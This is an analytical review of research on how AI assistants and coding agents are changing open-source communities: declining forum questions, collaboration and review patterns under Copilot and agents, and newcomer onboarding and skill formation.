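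Speed is not the only reason people ask AI instead of the forum. The same student needed courage to write a first post, and said that the forum's long posting rules and having to write in English put off some undergraduates. Others said they feared somebody would steal their research. On the Julia forum, one member now asks fewer questions, partly out of politeness, to save maintainers' time. BekahHW describes a new unwritten rule in developer communities that people should try AI first, which makes them worry about whether they have tried hard enough on their own before asking.

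In *Do LLMs (chatGPT) help in reducing basic questions happening in discourse (slack)?* (2025), several members of Julia's forum argued that a friendly forum would hold up better than Stack Overflow, which is known for closing questions. It probably has, since its loss of two thirds is much smaller than Stack Overflow's, but friendliness clearly wasn't enough to prevent a decline. AI also didn't cause every decline there. In *Discourse statistics?*, a thread from before ChatGPT, page views were already the only measure that had risen without a break.

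The change looks much smaller for Rust, another programming language. According to the Rust Survey Team's *2025 State of Rust Survey Results* (2026), the share of respondents who learn through forums, meetups and similar channels fell by about three percentage points, while most answers moved by less than one point from the previous year. The team sees the drop as a hint that questions are moving to LLMs. The 7,156 people who completed the survey were probably more attached to the community than the average Rust user, so the survey could easily have missed a larger drop among less involved users.

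Some project forums have closed altogether. rOpenSci (2026), which supports scientific software written in R, closed its forum in February after it had been largely inactive for years, citing the work of maintaining and moderating it. QuantEcon, which publishes open-source code and lectures for economics, closed its little-used forum because of a surge in spam, according to McKay (2025) in *Closure of discourse.quantecon.org*. Neither announcement attributes the lack of use to AI. Small forums also close for ordinary reasons, and counts from surviving forums leave them out.

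### Can people skip the question and arrive with a contribution?

A listener at FOSDEM asked whether newcomers might now fix their own problem with an LLM's help, submit the fix, and meet the community that way. Wagner agreed that some people could move through the phases faster, but thought most would still start with a question or similar contact. That is how newcomers arrived in the past, and AI assistants may be changing it.

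Members of the Julia community discussed AI after their 2026 conference. *Getting the best out of AI without endangering the community*, a summary of that discussion, suggests that newcomers may now join through pull requests rather than help channels, since AI makes a first contribution easier. Its author knows of no proper monitoring of this. According to a talk at the conference, agents had written around 80 percent of recent pull requests to Julia's main repository, but established developers also use agents heavily, so the figure is weak evidence about newcomers.

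Evidence from LAMMPS hints at the same pattern. While questions on its forum declined, its developers were struggling to keep up with contributed code, and researchers were still citing the software in large numbers. Fewer questions evidently didn't mean fewer contributions. It is unknown whether any of that code came from people who would once have started with a question, and finding out would require a count of first-time contributors.

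Contributed code also doesn't replace the feedback that questions gave. LAMMPS developers used the forum to learn which parts of the program to improve.

### Why chat is hard to measure

The evidence on chat servers is mostly anecdotal. Members of the Julia community say that easy questions have vanished from their Slack help channel and that the Slack now feels like a shell of what it was two years ago. They may well be right, but nobody has published message counts.

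Message counts don't show how many questions people ask, because several conversations run at once in a busy channel and consecutive messages may belong to different ones. In *A First Look at Developers' Live Chat on Gitter*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2021) studied eight communities on Gitter, a chat service popular with open-source projects at the time. They sorted messages into 749 conversations by hand, then tested four programs on the same task. The best scored only 0.47 on F1, a measure on which 1 means a perfect match. They used that program to split 1.4 million messages into 173,278 conversations, so any count of questions derived this way is approximate.

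The study used Gitter because anyone could read its chat history, whereas on Slack the administrators of each community control access. Its data end in November 2020. A comparable study of today's servers would need permission from each project, and the projects that agreed might differ from those that refused.

Forums are easier to read than chat channels but not much easier to track from outside. According to Discourse's *About Page Site Statistics Reference Guide*, a forum's public statistics cover the last day, week and month plus an all-time total, and count private messages as posts. The official Python forum's *About Discussions on Python.org* page lists 124 new topics, 2,478 posts and 1,574 sign-ups in one 30-day period. These numbers don't show a trend, so anyone who wants one has to save the page regularly or ask an administrator.

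### Which communities might hold up

Wagner and Allen expect the worst losses where people come for an answer and leave, as on Stack Overflow. They think communities built on relationships and shared stories will do better, especially if newcomers start by giving something rather than asking. They also think AI as a topic can bring people together. Whenever Grafana's staff talk about its MCP server, which connects AI tools to the software, members who are usually quiet turn up.

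This is plausible, but the speakers didn't compare the two types of community. Julia's members are attached to one another, yet their forum lost most of its posts. In-person events may hold up better. The 2026 developer meeting for JuMP, a Julia package for solving optimization problems, drew 60 people on the first day and 90 on the second, but without earlier figures it's unclear whether attendance has grown. One of the forum managers reported steady activity on a hobby forum more than 30 years old, but its members are getting older and newcomers don't fully replace those who leave.

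The LAMMPS users who seem to be doing best are in China, and they don't fit the speakers' description very well. According to a tutorial writer there with more than 14,000 followers on the messaging app WeChat, public chat groups for LAMMPS have reached 3,000 members, and basic questions usually get quick replies. AI should replace this kind of question answering most easily, but the groups also let people ask informally, in their own language, without first reading a long set of rules. Nobody has shown whether the groups are still growing, but they suggest that some of the English-language forum's losses come from how hard it is to ask there.

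## How AI assistants change collaboration inside projects

An AI assistant can completely replace a forum answer, but project members also have to agree on what to build and maintain it together. So it isn't clear that they will talk to each other less, even if fewer outsiders ask questions.

*Charting Uncertain Waters* (Feng, Milewicz and colleagues, 2025), written before there was much data, explores how AI might change open-source communities. It builds scenarios from four questions by the media theorist Marshall McLuhan: what a technology enhances, what it makes obsolete, what it brings back from the past, and what it turns into when people push it too far. In code review, AI could handle minor style checks and give reviewers time for design discussions and mentoring. But if projects rely on it too heavily, generic AI comments could make reviews transactional and weaken the bonds between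 contributors. The paper presents these as possible futures, to be tested later.

Code review bots from before language models were a precedent for the gloomier possibility. These bots comment automatically on pull requests and ask contributors for missing information before a maintainer looks. *Quality Gatekeepers* (2021) found that after projects adopted one, they merged more pull requests, and contributors and maintainers communicated less.

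### Maintainers who got Copilot for free

GitHub Copilot launched to the public in June 2022 as a tool that suggested code while the developer typed. It cost $10 a month, but GitHub gave it free to maintainers of the most popular projects, chosen by a secret ranking. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) compares developers just above and just below the ranking's cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity design. These developers should be much alike apart from the free access, so a sudden difference between them is probably an effect of Copilot. Two of the five researchers worked at Microsoft and GitHub, and GitHub supplied data and funding.

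The team followed 187,489 developers from July 2022 to July 2024. Its main analysis covers 50,032 maintainers of popular projects and measures how they divided their public GitHub activity, not their working hours. Among those eligible for free Copilot, coding's share of activity was 5.4 percentage points higher, a relative rise of 12.4 percent. The share for project management, which includes handling issues and reviewing pull requests, was 10 points lower, a relative fall of 24.9 percent. Eligible developers asked others for reviews less often, assigned them fewer issues and reviewed fewer pull requests. They also worked in projects with 17 fewer peers, against a baseline of 22. The effects peaked in the third quarter and later settled at about 2.5 percent for coding and 8 percent for project management.

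The drop in project management fits the prediction of less human contact, but its size is hard to believe. Free access raised the share of developers who ever used Copilot from about 10 percent to 16 percent, so roughly 84 percent of eligible developers never used it. If those developers didn't change, a 10-point drop overall would require users to cut project management's share of their activity by about 60 points each, yet the typical share was only about 40 percent. Perhaps the users changed how their colleagues worked, or the projects on either side of the cut-off differed in ways the team's checks missed.

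The drop in peers may also reflect a change in which projects developers work on. Eligible developers became active in 15 more new projects than the others and moved toward smaller ones. Someone who spends evenings on a new solo project has fewer collaborators on average, even if conversation in the old project continues as before. The old project does get less of that person's attention, though.

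### More contributors, more comments and slower merges

Copilot's effect looks different when measured by project instead of by person. Song, Agarwal and Wen (2024), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development*, compared 4,491 projects where developers used Copilot with 3,146 where they didn't, using data from January 2021 to December 2022. GitHub gave them the proportion of each project's contributors who used Copilot each month. The comparison projects used code editors that Copilot didn't support.

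Projects started using Copilot at different times, so the team used a generalized synthetic control method. It uses data from projects without Copilot to predict what each Copilot project's figures would have been without the tool. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual and predicted figures.

| Monthly measure for a project | Estimated change with Copilot |
|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | +5.9% |
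| Developers with a merged pull request | +3.4% |
| Merged pull requests per developer | +2.1% |
| Average time to merge a pull request | +8% |
| Comments per merged pull request | +6.5% |
| People commenting per merged pull request | +1.7% |
| Comments per person per merged pull request | +5.9% |

More people contributed, and each change took more discussion and more time. The number of commenters per change barely rose, so most of the extra discussion came from the same people writing more. Discussions also covered a wider range of topics and went through more rounds. Core developers (those who control the code) completed more reviews, so the delay can't be explained by them coding more and reviewing less.

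Overall, the projects still merged pull requests faster, with 4.1 percent more merged within three days. The gains went mostly to core developers, whose share of merged pull requests rose by 6.5 percent. Changes from occasional contributors took 5.4 percent longer to merge relative to the project's average. Song and colleagues suggest that people who know a project less well submit AI-assisted code that fits it less well and needs more explaining.

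Hoffmann and colleagues found that maintainers reviewed less, while this study found that core developers reviewed more. Both could be right, because Hoffmann and colleagues followed people across projects and this study followed the projects themselves. Its main sample included only projects with at least three contributors a month, which excluded any project whose team had shrunk to one person and an assistant. The results therefore show what happened where collaboration continued. A further check that included projects with two developers gave similar results, but that hardly removes the problem. The study also counted comments only on changes that maintainers accepted, so it missed discussion of rejected changes.

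### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's government banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns on March 31, 2023, and access returned on April 28. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) uses difference-in-differences to compare 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal over 16 weeks around the ban, with the French and Portuguese users as the comparison group. It measures "knowledge sharing" by counting pull request reviews, new issues and discussion posts. Two thirds of the total is reviews, so the measure is closer to collaboration than to answering strangers' questions.

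A study of Italy's temporary ChatGPT ban concludes that access to the tool increases knowledge sharing by 9.6 percent, the opposite of the fall on Stack Overflow. However, the 9.6 percent is how far sharing in Italy rose above its pre-ban level once ChatGPT was back, so it compares two periods in which Italians had the tool. If access increases sharing, losing access should reduce it. During the ban, sharing in Italy fell by an estimated 2.8 percent relative to the comparison countries, which is too little to distinguish from no change.

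Bonabi and colleagues suggest that developers who regained access to ChatGPT had spare time and used some of it to help others. Other possible explanations are that they were catching up on reviews and issues they had postponed in April, or that something unrelated happened in Italy in May. Some Italians used VPNs to get around the ban, which could hide a fall during the ban but couldn't produce a rise after it. In the four weeks after access returned, the estimated weekly increases were 3, 6, 21 and 11 percent, and only the third was statistically significant on its own. The whole gain came from developers with moderate GitHub experience, whose sharing rose 22.3 percent.

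The result is decent evidence that ChatGPT didn't quickly reduce collaboration between teammates in early 2023, but weak evidence that it increased collaboration. The average developer in the sample logged only about one act of sharing every two weeks, so modest changes in behavior change the percentage a lot.

### Projects that publish their AI chats

Those three studies cover early tools, and the data in two of them end before mid-2023. Studies from 2026 cover assistants that can edit several files and agents that open pull requests themselves, but most of these studies have weaker designs.

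*From Conversation to Contribution* (Fang, Zhang et al., 2026) examines 1,240 projects whose developers saved their conversations with Cursor, Copilot, Claude Code and similar tools alongside the code. It compares each project before and after its first saved chat. In the main group of 608 projects, the average number of active contributors rose from 1.4 to 1.7. The median stayed at 1, so in both periods at least half of these projects had no more than one active contributor and therefore no collaboration to change.

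A second group of 114 older projects from the same set, with five contributors on average, is more informative. Participation didn't broaden in this group, and the average share of active contributors fell from 87.9 to 74.1 percent. In both groups, a few people kept writing most of the comments and reviews. Comments per issue or pull request rose from 1.4 to 2.0 in the main group, but there were so few comments overall that the increase could be chance.

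Issues fell from 29.6 to 19.2 percent of all issues and pull requests opened, and the average time to resolve an issue rose from 10.5 to 29.4 days. People may have stopped discussing problems and started sending fixes. Many projects may also have been winding down, since average monthly commits fell from 19.2 to 7.7 after the first chat. Without a comparison group, it's impossible to say how much of either trend AI caused.

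### Four times as many comments in vLLM and SGLang

vLLM and SGLang are open-source programs for running large language models on servers, and their developers took up AI coding tools early. Li, Ye and Olowoniyi (2026), in *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, collected all 33,228 pull requests the two projects merged up to June 2026.

| Average | vLLM, Feb–Sep 2023 | vLLM, Jan 2025–Jun 2026 | SGLang, Jan–May 2024 | SGLang, Jan 2025–Jun 2026 |
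|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests per month | 38 | 797 | 42 | 743 |
| Authors per month | 12 | 274 | 14 | 186 |
| Comments per merged pull request | 0.87 | 3.63 | 0.74 | 2.81 |
| Median lines added per pull request | 18 | 19 | 26 | 22 |

Comments per change rose 4.2 times in vLLM and 3.8 times in SGLang. The typical change stayed the same size, so bigger changes don't seem to explain the rise. Li and colleagues attribute 80 to 85 percent of the increase to humans. That estimate is uncertain because it assumes that bots wrote a rising share of comments, reaching 15 percent in the latest period, and this assumption rests partly on only ten recent pull requests. Still, bots would have had to write about three quarters of recent comments for the number of human comments per change to have stayed flat, and their share in the ten sampled pull requests was far lower.

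The study's main weakness is that it classified accounts as human or bot, so a reply that someone generated with an assistant and pasted in counts as human. So does a one-word approval. The same problem affects the finding that bots opened fewer than 0.2 percent of merged pull requests. Nearly all the code came from people's accounts, but nobody knows how much of it people wrote. The study's count of replies also leaves out comments attached to particular lines of code, where much of a detailed review happens.

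Growth, rather than AI, could account for most of the rise. vLLM's authors merged about three pull requests each per month in both periods, so the project grew because it had 20 times as many people, and people who are new to each other need to explain more than long-time colleagues do. SGLang's authors went from about three to four. The two projects at least show that heavy use of AI does not always reduce discussion.

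### One person and an agent

A pull request written by hand normally involves an author and a reviewer. When an agent writes the code, the reviewer can be the only person involved. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* classified its agent-written pull requests from May to July 2025 by who reviewed them and who added commits. In 78.9 percent, a single person did both. In another 9.8 percent, one person reviewed the change and nobody edited it. The other 11.3 percent involved two or more people.

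Small teams raise those figures. Projects with one to five contributors averaged about 50 agent-written pull requests each in the three months, against six or seven in larger projects, and a solo developer has no colleague to ask. These averages don't quite add up to the study's total, but small projects account for more than half of the pull requests either way. Larger projects involved several people more often, but one person working alone was still the most common arrangement.

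The study has no matching figures for human-written pull requests in the same projects. Many of those are also merged without a second opinion, so it is unclear what share of the pull requests made with agents would otherwise have started a conversation. The study classifies pull requests by their reviewers and committers, so it may miss colleagues who only commented. Still, an agent makes it easy to finish a change that once needed a second person, and in 2025 most people who used an agent on a pull request finished it alone.

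### What happened after a project's first bot

*When Bots Join the Team* (Shi and Gong, 2026) provides longer-term evidence on older bots. It tracked 2,991 projects for two years before and two years after each project's first regular bot joined. These bots were rule-based programs such as Dependabot, which proposes updates to the outside packages a project uses. They can't hold a conversation, and Shi and Gong call any lesson for more capable agents conjecture.

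They set out two theories. In the displacement theory, people get to know each other partly by doing dull jobs together, so automating those jobs removes the contact. In the infrastructure theory, a bot that behaves predictably under a known name gives people something stable to organize around. Their results favor the second. With bots excluded, an index of how much the same people kept contributing from month to month rose from 22 to 40 percent. Chains of people overwriting each other's recent work fell from 0.64 to 0.23 per active contributor per month.

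Much of this could have happened without the bot. Conflicts were rising just before the bots arrived, and projects may adopt a bot when things are bad and would soon have improved anyway. Some projects had also barely started. The researchers could calculate a conflict rate for 2,868 projects in the year after adoption but only 2,383 in the year before, presumably because the others had no active contributors yet. A new project will show more repeat contributors as it gets going, whatever tools it installs. Without a comparison group, the study can't separate these effects from the bot's.

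Dependabot comments in public, where everyone can see what it did and complain about it, while an assistant in one developer's editor leaves nothing for teammates to see. Shi and Gong argue that taking part in the shared record helps a group organize itself, and they cite the longer merge times under Copilot as consistent with that. If they're right, an agent that works in the open under its own name should do less harm to a team than the same model in private chats. Nobody has tested this directly.

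### Routine questions and questions of judgment

None of these studies tracked which of a team's questions went to an assistant and which to a colleague. Fang and colleagues come closest, because they could read what developers asked the assistant. A session could have several purposes. About 35 percent involved writing code, 24 percent reporting an error, 19 percent asking for an explanation and 16 percent handing over a task. Developers asked the assistant to check whether something was correct or safe in only 4 percent of sessions.

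A developer might once have asked a teammate to explain code or help with an error. These are routine questions, because the answer is somewhere in the code or the documentation and the person asking can usually test it in a minute. In the river-gauge library that Ines uses, "Which function reads the date?" is routine, but "Should we keep supporting files with no date?" requires judgment. The answer depends on who still has such files, what the maintainers promised them, and who will fix the code when it breaks. An assistant can list these considerations, but the maintainers have to deal with the consequences of the decision.

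Questions about context, such as why the library expects the month first, fall in between. An agent that can search old commits and issues may find the reason faster than any teammate, provided somebody wrote it down. As agents get better at this, more of these questions will probably become routine. People will still have to answer the ones that need a decision or whose answer exists only in someone's memory. Feng and colleagues worry that AI-generated documentation could make the reasons for a design harder to find by burying them under a lot of text that merely describes it.

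Stack Overflow's 2026 survey is loosely consistent with this pattern. Most respondents still named the people they work with as a source of answers, but the survey didn't cover what they ask those people about.

With this distinction, less talk in a project and more talk in its reviews are easy to reconcile. The numbers here are invented.

| One project, one month | Before assistants | After |
|---|---|---|
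| Routine questions between teammates | 60 | 20 |
| Messages per question | 3 | 3 |
| Pull requests | 20 | 30 |
| Comments per pull request | 4 | 5 |
| Total messages | 260 | 210 |

With AI assistants, the team exchanges 19 percent fewer messages overall, but each pull request gets 25 percent more comments. Whether a researcher finds more or less collaboration therefore depends on whether they count only pull request comments or all messages.

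Some of the extra discussion during review may be discussion that used to happen before anyone wrote the code. Contributors used to ask whether maintainers wanted a feature, partly because building it took a week. If an agent builds it in an hour, it's easier to submit the code and find out. The discussion then happens in the pull request, after someone has already committed to one solution. This could explain the shift from issues to pull requests in the published-chat projects and the longer merge times for occasional contributors, though neither study shows that it does. If it does, the higher comment counts come partly from skipping a shorter conversation earlier.

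More review comments can therefore mean that reviewers have more time to discuss design, as in the optimistic scenario, or that they are asking contributors to explain code the contributors didn't write. Song and colleagues offer both explanations for their result. Their topic analysis shows that the discussions became more varied, which is consistent with either. Someone would have to read the comments to tell the two explanations apart.

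### What public records miss

All of these studies rely on public GitHub activity, but much of the relevant behavior happens elsewhere. Hoffmann and colleagues found that 45.5 percent of Copilot use fell in weeks when the developer had no public activity. They guess that about half of these developers' activity is in private projects.

GitHub data also leaves out conversations in team chat, meetings and email. If two maintainers stop messaging each other on Slack because each now asks an assistant, their pull requests look the same as before. Conversely, a team that moves its design discussions from GitHub to a weekly call appears to collaborate less, though it may be collaborating more.

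The biggest gap is the private chats, which hold the questions that teammates no longer ask each other and often the reasoning behind a change. Published logs are rare and come from developers who chose to share them, mostly in tiny projects. Fang and colleagues also surveyed some of these developers. Of the 25 who replied, 68 percent were willing to share their chats with a project, but some worried about looking incompetent, giving reviewers more to read, or exposing their ideas to competitors.

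## Whether newcomers still join, learn and stay

Fewer public questions would do less harm if new contributors kept arriving some other way. Two studies from the summer of 2026 looked at newcomers directly, using difference-in-differences on projects that had adopted coding agents. One found newcomers losing ground, and the other found no change.

### Two studies of projects that adopted agents

*Augmentation with Dilution* (Zhang, Jiang and Koziolek, 2026) followed 11,097 GitHub repositories from January 2023 to May 2026. Projects adopt agents at different times, so an ordinary regression uses early adopters as part of the comparison group for late adopters. If the effect of agents grows over time, the early adopters are still changing, which distorts the estimate. The study avoids this with a method by Sun and Abraham, which groups projects by when they adopted agents, estimates the effect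 for each group at each point after adoption, and then averages the results.

The number of human contributors didn't change significantly, and people's share of participation fell slightly, by 0.019. Newcomers' share fell by 3.7 percentage points immediately after adoption and stayed at about that lower level. Review depth rose 5.3 percent, which the researchers interpret as work moving from writing code to reviewing it. The estimated increase was 0.0168, which implies a starting level of about 0.32, so the absolute change is small.

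Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Code Complexity from Newcomer Participation*, tested whether agents crowd newcomers out by taking the simple tasks and making code harder to read. They counted a project as an adopter from its first commit of a configuration file for an agent such as Cursor or Claude Code, and found 1,888 such projects on GitHub. The main analysis compares only the 603 with a real history before adoption to similar projects that hadn't adopted an agent.

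The team found no significant fall in the number of newcomers with any of several estimators. The estimates ranged from a small increase to a slight dip under the most cautious assumption about earlier trends. Onboarding and retention didn't change either. Projects also didn't mark fewer issues as suitable for beginners, though few issues carry such labels and the team couldn't check whether the two groups had followed parallel trends.

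Code became more complex. Cognitive complexity, a score for how hard a function is to follow, rose about 11 percent in Python, a quarter of the increase an earlier study had estimated. Cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through a function, rose 3 to 4 percent across all languages. Newcomer participation did not fall, even in the groups of projects where complexity rose.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
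|---|---|---|
| Main sample | 11,097 repositories | 603 adopters and matched non-adopters |
| Check on the method | Estimator suited to staggered adoption | Several estimators and trend assumptions |
| Newcomers | Share down 3.7 points | Number, onboarding and retention unchanged |
| Other people | Total number of contributors unchanged | |
| Code and review | Reviews 5.3% deeper | Complexity up 3–4%, or 11% on the Python measure |

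### How newcomers' share can fall while their number holds

The two results can both be true if agents add pull requests and nobody leaves. The numbers here are invented.

| Pull requests in one project | Before agents | After agents |
|---|---|---|
| From newcomers | 20 | 20 |
| From other people | 80 | 80 |
| From agents | 0 | 23 |
| Total | 100 | 123 |
| Newcomers' share | 20% | 16.3% |

Newcomers' share falls by 3.7 points although they send the same number of pull requests as before. This is presumably what Zhang and colleagues mean by "dilution." They say people's share falls as AI-generated pull requests accumulate, and conclude that agents aren't displacing human contributors.

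The calculation only works if the total includes the agents' pull requests. If it counts only people, the same 3.7-point drop is much worse. For example, if a project has 100 contributors before and after, and the newcomers among them fall from 20 to about 16, it has lost almost a fifth of its newcomers and established contributors have replaced them. Zhang and colleagues found that the total number of contributors held steady, which fits this case just as well.

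Their figures also don't quite fit pure dilution. If agents only add pull requests to the total, people's overall share must fall by more points than newcomers' share, because newcomers are only some of the people. In the invented table, people's share of pull requests falls from 100 percent to 81 percent. Zhang and colleagues instead found a larger loss for newcomers, 0.037 compared with 0.019 for people as a whole. Either the two measures use different totals, or established contributors gained share relative to newcomers. Established contributors who use agents might be sending more changes under their own names, which would reduce newcomers' share without driving any away.

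Dilution still seems the likelier explanation, mostly because Xu and colleagues found that the number of newcomers held steady. The drop also probably came too soon for newcomers to have been reacting to a project's choice of tools. But dilution should have kept growing as agents wrote more code, and the drop stayed the same size. Even if dilution is the cause, a smaller share could still hurt newcomers, because a maintainer with 123 pull requests to read instead of 100 has less time for each of the 20 from newcomers.

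### What a comparison of projects misses

Both studies measure a project's adoption of agents, but not what happens when a person starts asking an assistant instead of other people. Ines, the newcomer from the river authority, can ask an assistant about her library whether or not its maintainers use one.

Neither study could detect a general loss of newcomers like the one Grafana's team suspected, because users of the comparison projects also have AI, and difference-in-differences removes any change common to both groups. Suppose people stopped asking for help in public because of assistants, and this cut the arrival of newcomers by 30 percent everywhere. Adopting and non-adopting projects would both lose 30 percent, and the estimated effect of adoption would be zero.

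The comparison group may also contain agent users. Nearly half of the agent-using projects that Robbes and colleagues found in February 2026 had no agent files. If projects like these ended up among Xu and colleagues' non-adopters, the estimate would be too close to zero. The 603 adopters are also the older projects, less than a third of those the team found, so the result is weak evidence about young projects, where agents are most common.

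A newcomer to a project isn't necessarily a beginner. Researchers often define a newcomer as someone sending their first pull request to a repository, as Hoshikawa, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) do in *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests*. An experienced developer with an agent can now fix a bug in an unfamiliar project in one evening and never come back. If such visitors are replacing people who would have stayed to learn, the number of newcomers could hold steady while the supply of future maintainers shrinks. Xu and colleagues' finding on retention is evidence against this. But agents are recent (Claude Code came out in February 2025), and volunteers have usually needed two to three years to gain access to a project's repository, so an effect on the supply of maintainers may not be visible yet.

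### Fewer beginner tasks in popular projects

Projects recruit partly by labeling some issues "good first issue." These tasks are small and separate from the rest of the code, so a newcomer can finish one while learning how to run the tests, follow the project's conventions and get through review. They are open source's most deliberate form of legitimate peripheral participation. An agent can do many of them in minutes, and contributors to the compiler project LLVM have debated how that affects apprenticeship.

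Hoshikawa and colleagues examined 37 of the most popular software projects on GitHub from July 2021 to June 2025. Thirty of them used labels to mark issues as suitable for beginners, and 3,300 of 406,826 issues had such a label. The share of issues with a beginner label fell 31 percent, from an average of 0.91 percent until January 2024 to 0.63 percent afterward. Newcomers kept responding to about 27 percent of the labeled issues, but maintainers accepted 61.9 percent of the resulting pull requests in the year to June 2023, 48.5 percent in the next year and 42.2 percent in the year to June 2025.

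| Newcomers' pull requests for beginner issues | July 2021–June 2022 | July 2024–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 97 | 53 |
| Features | 40 | 35 |
| Documentation | 19 | 40 |
| Other | 98 | 126 |
| Total | 254 | 254 |

Newcomers sent as many of these pull requests in the last year as in the first, but for fewer issues. If the projects received about the same number of issues each year, newcomers took up roughly 235 labeled issues in the first year and 160 in the last, so the number of pull requests per issue rose from about 1.1 to 1.6. A project normally accepts one fix per issue, so this crowding alone would lower the acceptance rate. It doesn't fully explain the drop, because the rate had already fallen a year earlier, before crowding increased.

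The evidence for a link to AI is weak. Only seven of the 30 projects showed a clear decline in labeling beginner issues, while 21 showed no trend and two an increase. The video downloader yt-dlp added spam protections in August 2024, and its use of the labels then dropped sharply. The game engine Godot labeled no beginner issues for 17 months, during which it changed its contribution rules to deal with spam. The web framework Next.js also used the labels less, but its rules did not visibly change. Hoshikawa and colleagues suspect that low-quality or AI-generated submissions made the labels less attractive to maintainers, but they call this anecdotal.

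Newcomers' descriptions of their changes also became 57 percent longer over the four years, and the increase began in January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. Longer descriptions didn't improve the odds of acceptance. If an assistant writes them, maintainers learn less from a careful explanation than they used to.

Established developers may be using agents for some of the small jobs too. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) examined 9,427 agent-written pull requests and grouped the developers by experience in the project. The most experienced fifth or so mostly delegated documentation and testing, while the others spread their agents' work more evenly over bug fixes, features, documentation and tests. Documentation is a common first task, but newcomers in the popular projects sent twice as many documentation changes at the end as at the beginning, so agents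 evidently aren't doing all of it. Cynthia, Das and Roy left out anyone who had no pull request before 2025, so their results can't show how recent first-timers use agents.

### What newcomers learn from review

Ines could have used an assistant to find the six lines to change, but she needed a reviewer to tell her that some users have files with no date. Knowledge like this often isn't written down. Hoshikawa and colleagues cite earlier research that identified direct mentoring as the key to newcomers' success.

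Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, compared how much feedback people get with and without an agent as co-author. The table covers accepted pull requests from people who previously had no code in the project.

| | Without a visible agent | Co-authored with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 80,396 | 13,618 |
| Comments per pull request | 2.99 | 0.18 |
| Reviews per pull request | 5.52 | 0.15 |
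| No feedback from another person | 23% | 87% |
| Average time to merge | 3.7 days | about 4 hours |

Without an agent, these outsiders got more reviews than the project's established developers, but with one they got the fewest comments and were the most likely to get no response from anyone else. If they really were newcomers, the people who most need a mentor would usually be getting their contributions merged without discussion.

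Most of these outsiders probably weren't newcomers. Gao and colleagues checked whose code was in each project only once, just before its first agent-assisted pull request. Someone who joined a week later and sent 50 changes still counts as an outsider for all 50. Outsiders sent 16,053 agent-assisted pull requests, and only 1,797 people in the study sent any, so the outsiders averaged at least 8.9 each. Many must have become regular members of the team, and a four-hour merge with no comments looks like people approving their own work. Gao and colleagues also suspect that developers gave agents the easier tasks, which need less review. The table is therefore better evidence about how insiders use agents than about what happens to a beginner's first attempt.

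*Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) cites organizers of events such as unitaryHACK, a hackathon for quantum computing projects, who say that unverified AI-generated contributions have shifted maintainers' time from mentoring to checking submissions. It recommends that maintainers set aside time for mentored coding and debugging, and that newcomers try their own approach before asking for generated code. It also suggests follow-up tasks without AI to see whether people can use what they learned.

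### An experiment on learning with an assistant

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with 52 developers, which came out of a fellowship program at Anthropic, a company that sells AI assistants. Participants had used Python at least weekly for over a year but didn't know Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Anthropic describes them as mostly junior, although 29 of the 52 had been coding for seven years or more.

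After a warm-up without AI, participants had 35 minutes to write a timer that prints every second while other functions run, and a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Half of them had an assistant beside their code, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the full solution if they asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, with 14 questions on debugging, reading code and the library's concepts. Participants knew about the quiz but were told to finish the tasks as fast as they could.

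Participants who used AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, and those who didn't averaged 67 percent. That gap is 17 percentage points, so the AI group's score was about a quarter lower, not "17 percent lower" as people usually quote it. The gap was largest on debugging. The AI group finished about two minutes faster, but that difference could be due to chance. Participants without AI ran into more errors, and the researchers think that solving them taught people to debug.

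The researchers then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
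| Delegated everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then delegated | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the assistant find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people who used AI to understand the code averaged about 69 percent, as high as the people without AI. The 12 who relied on it to write or repair code averaged about 33 percent. These groups are tiny. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions might have done well anyway.

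The experiment also compared AI help with no help at all, whereas the usual alternative in open source is help from a person. A forum regular who pastes in a finished fix may teach as little as an AI assistant does. Anthropic's list of questions the study leaves open includes how AI help differs from human help and whether a quiz taken minutes later predicts long-term skill.

### The case that AI help speeds entry

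Many people never made a first contribution because they couldn't get the project to run, were afraid to ask, or had nobody to explain the code. AI assistants remove much of that difficulty. Shen and Tamkin cite an earlier experiment in which developers with GitHub Copilot finished a task 55.5 percent faster, and novices gained most. The 25 developers whom Fang and colleagues surveyed generally thought that AI lowers the barriers to contributing to open source. This sample was likely to favor AI, since 84 percent already used it for open-source work and only about 4 percent of the people invited replied. Song and colleagues found that the number of developers with accepted changes rose under Copilot, which is consistent with lower barriers.

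Speed could in principle make up for shallower learning. A newcomer who learns a quarter less from each task but finishes twice as many would learn more overall. That didn't happen in the Trio experiment, because people learning an unfamiliar library with AI weren't reliably faster. Today's agents are much faster than a 2024 sidebar chatbot, but someone who uses one to skip the work would be like the people in the experiment who delegated everything.

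Some trials have found that AI improves learning, and others that it harms it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people. Access to an assistant raised their later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain came mainly from people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had it generate text lost their gains when they no longer had the assistant. In other trials, with 1,222 participants in all, people did better while they had AI but about 0.42 standard deviations worse afterward. The harm was concentrated among those who asked for solutions instead of hints.

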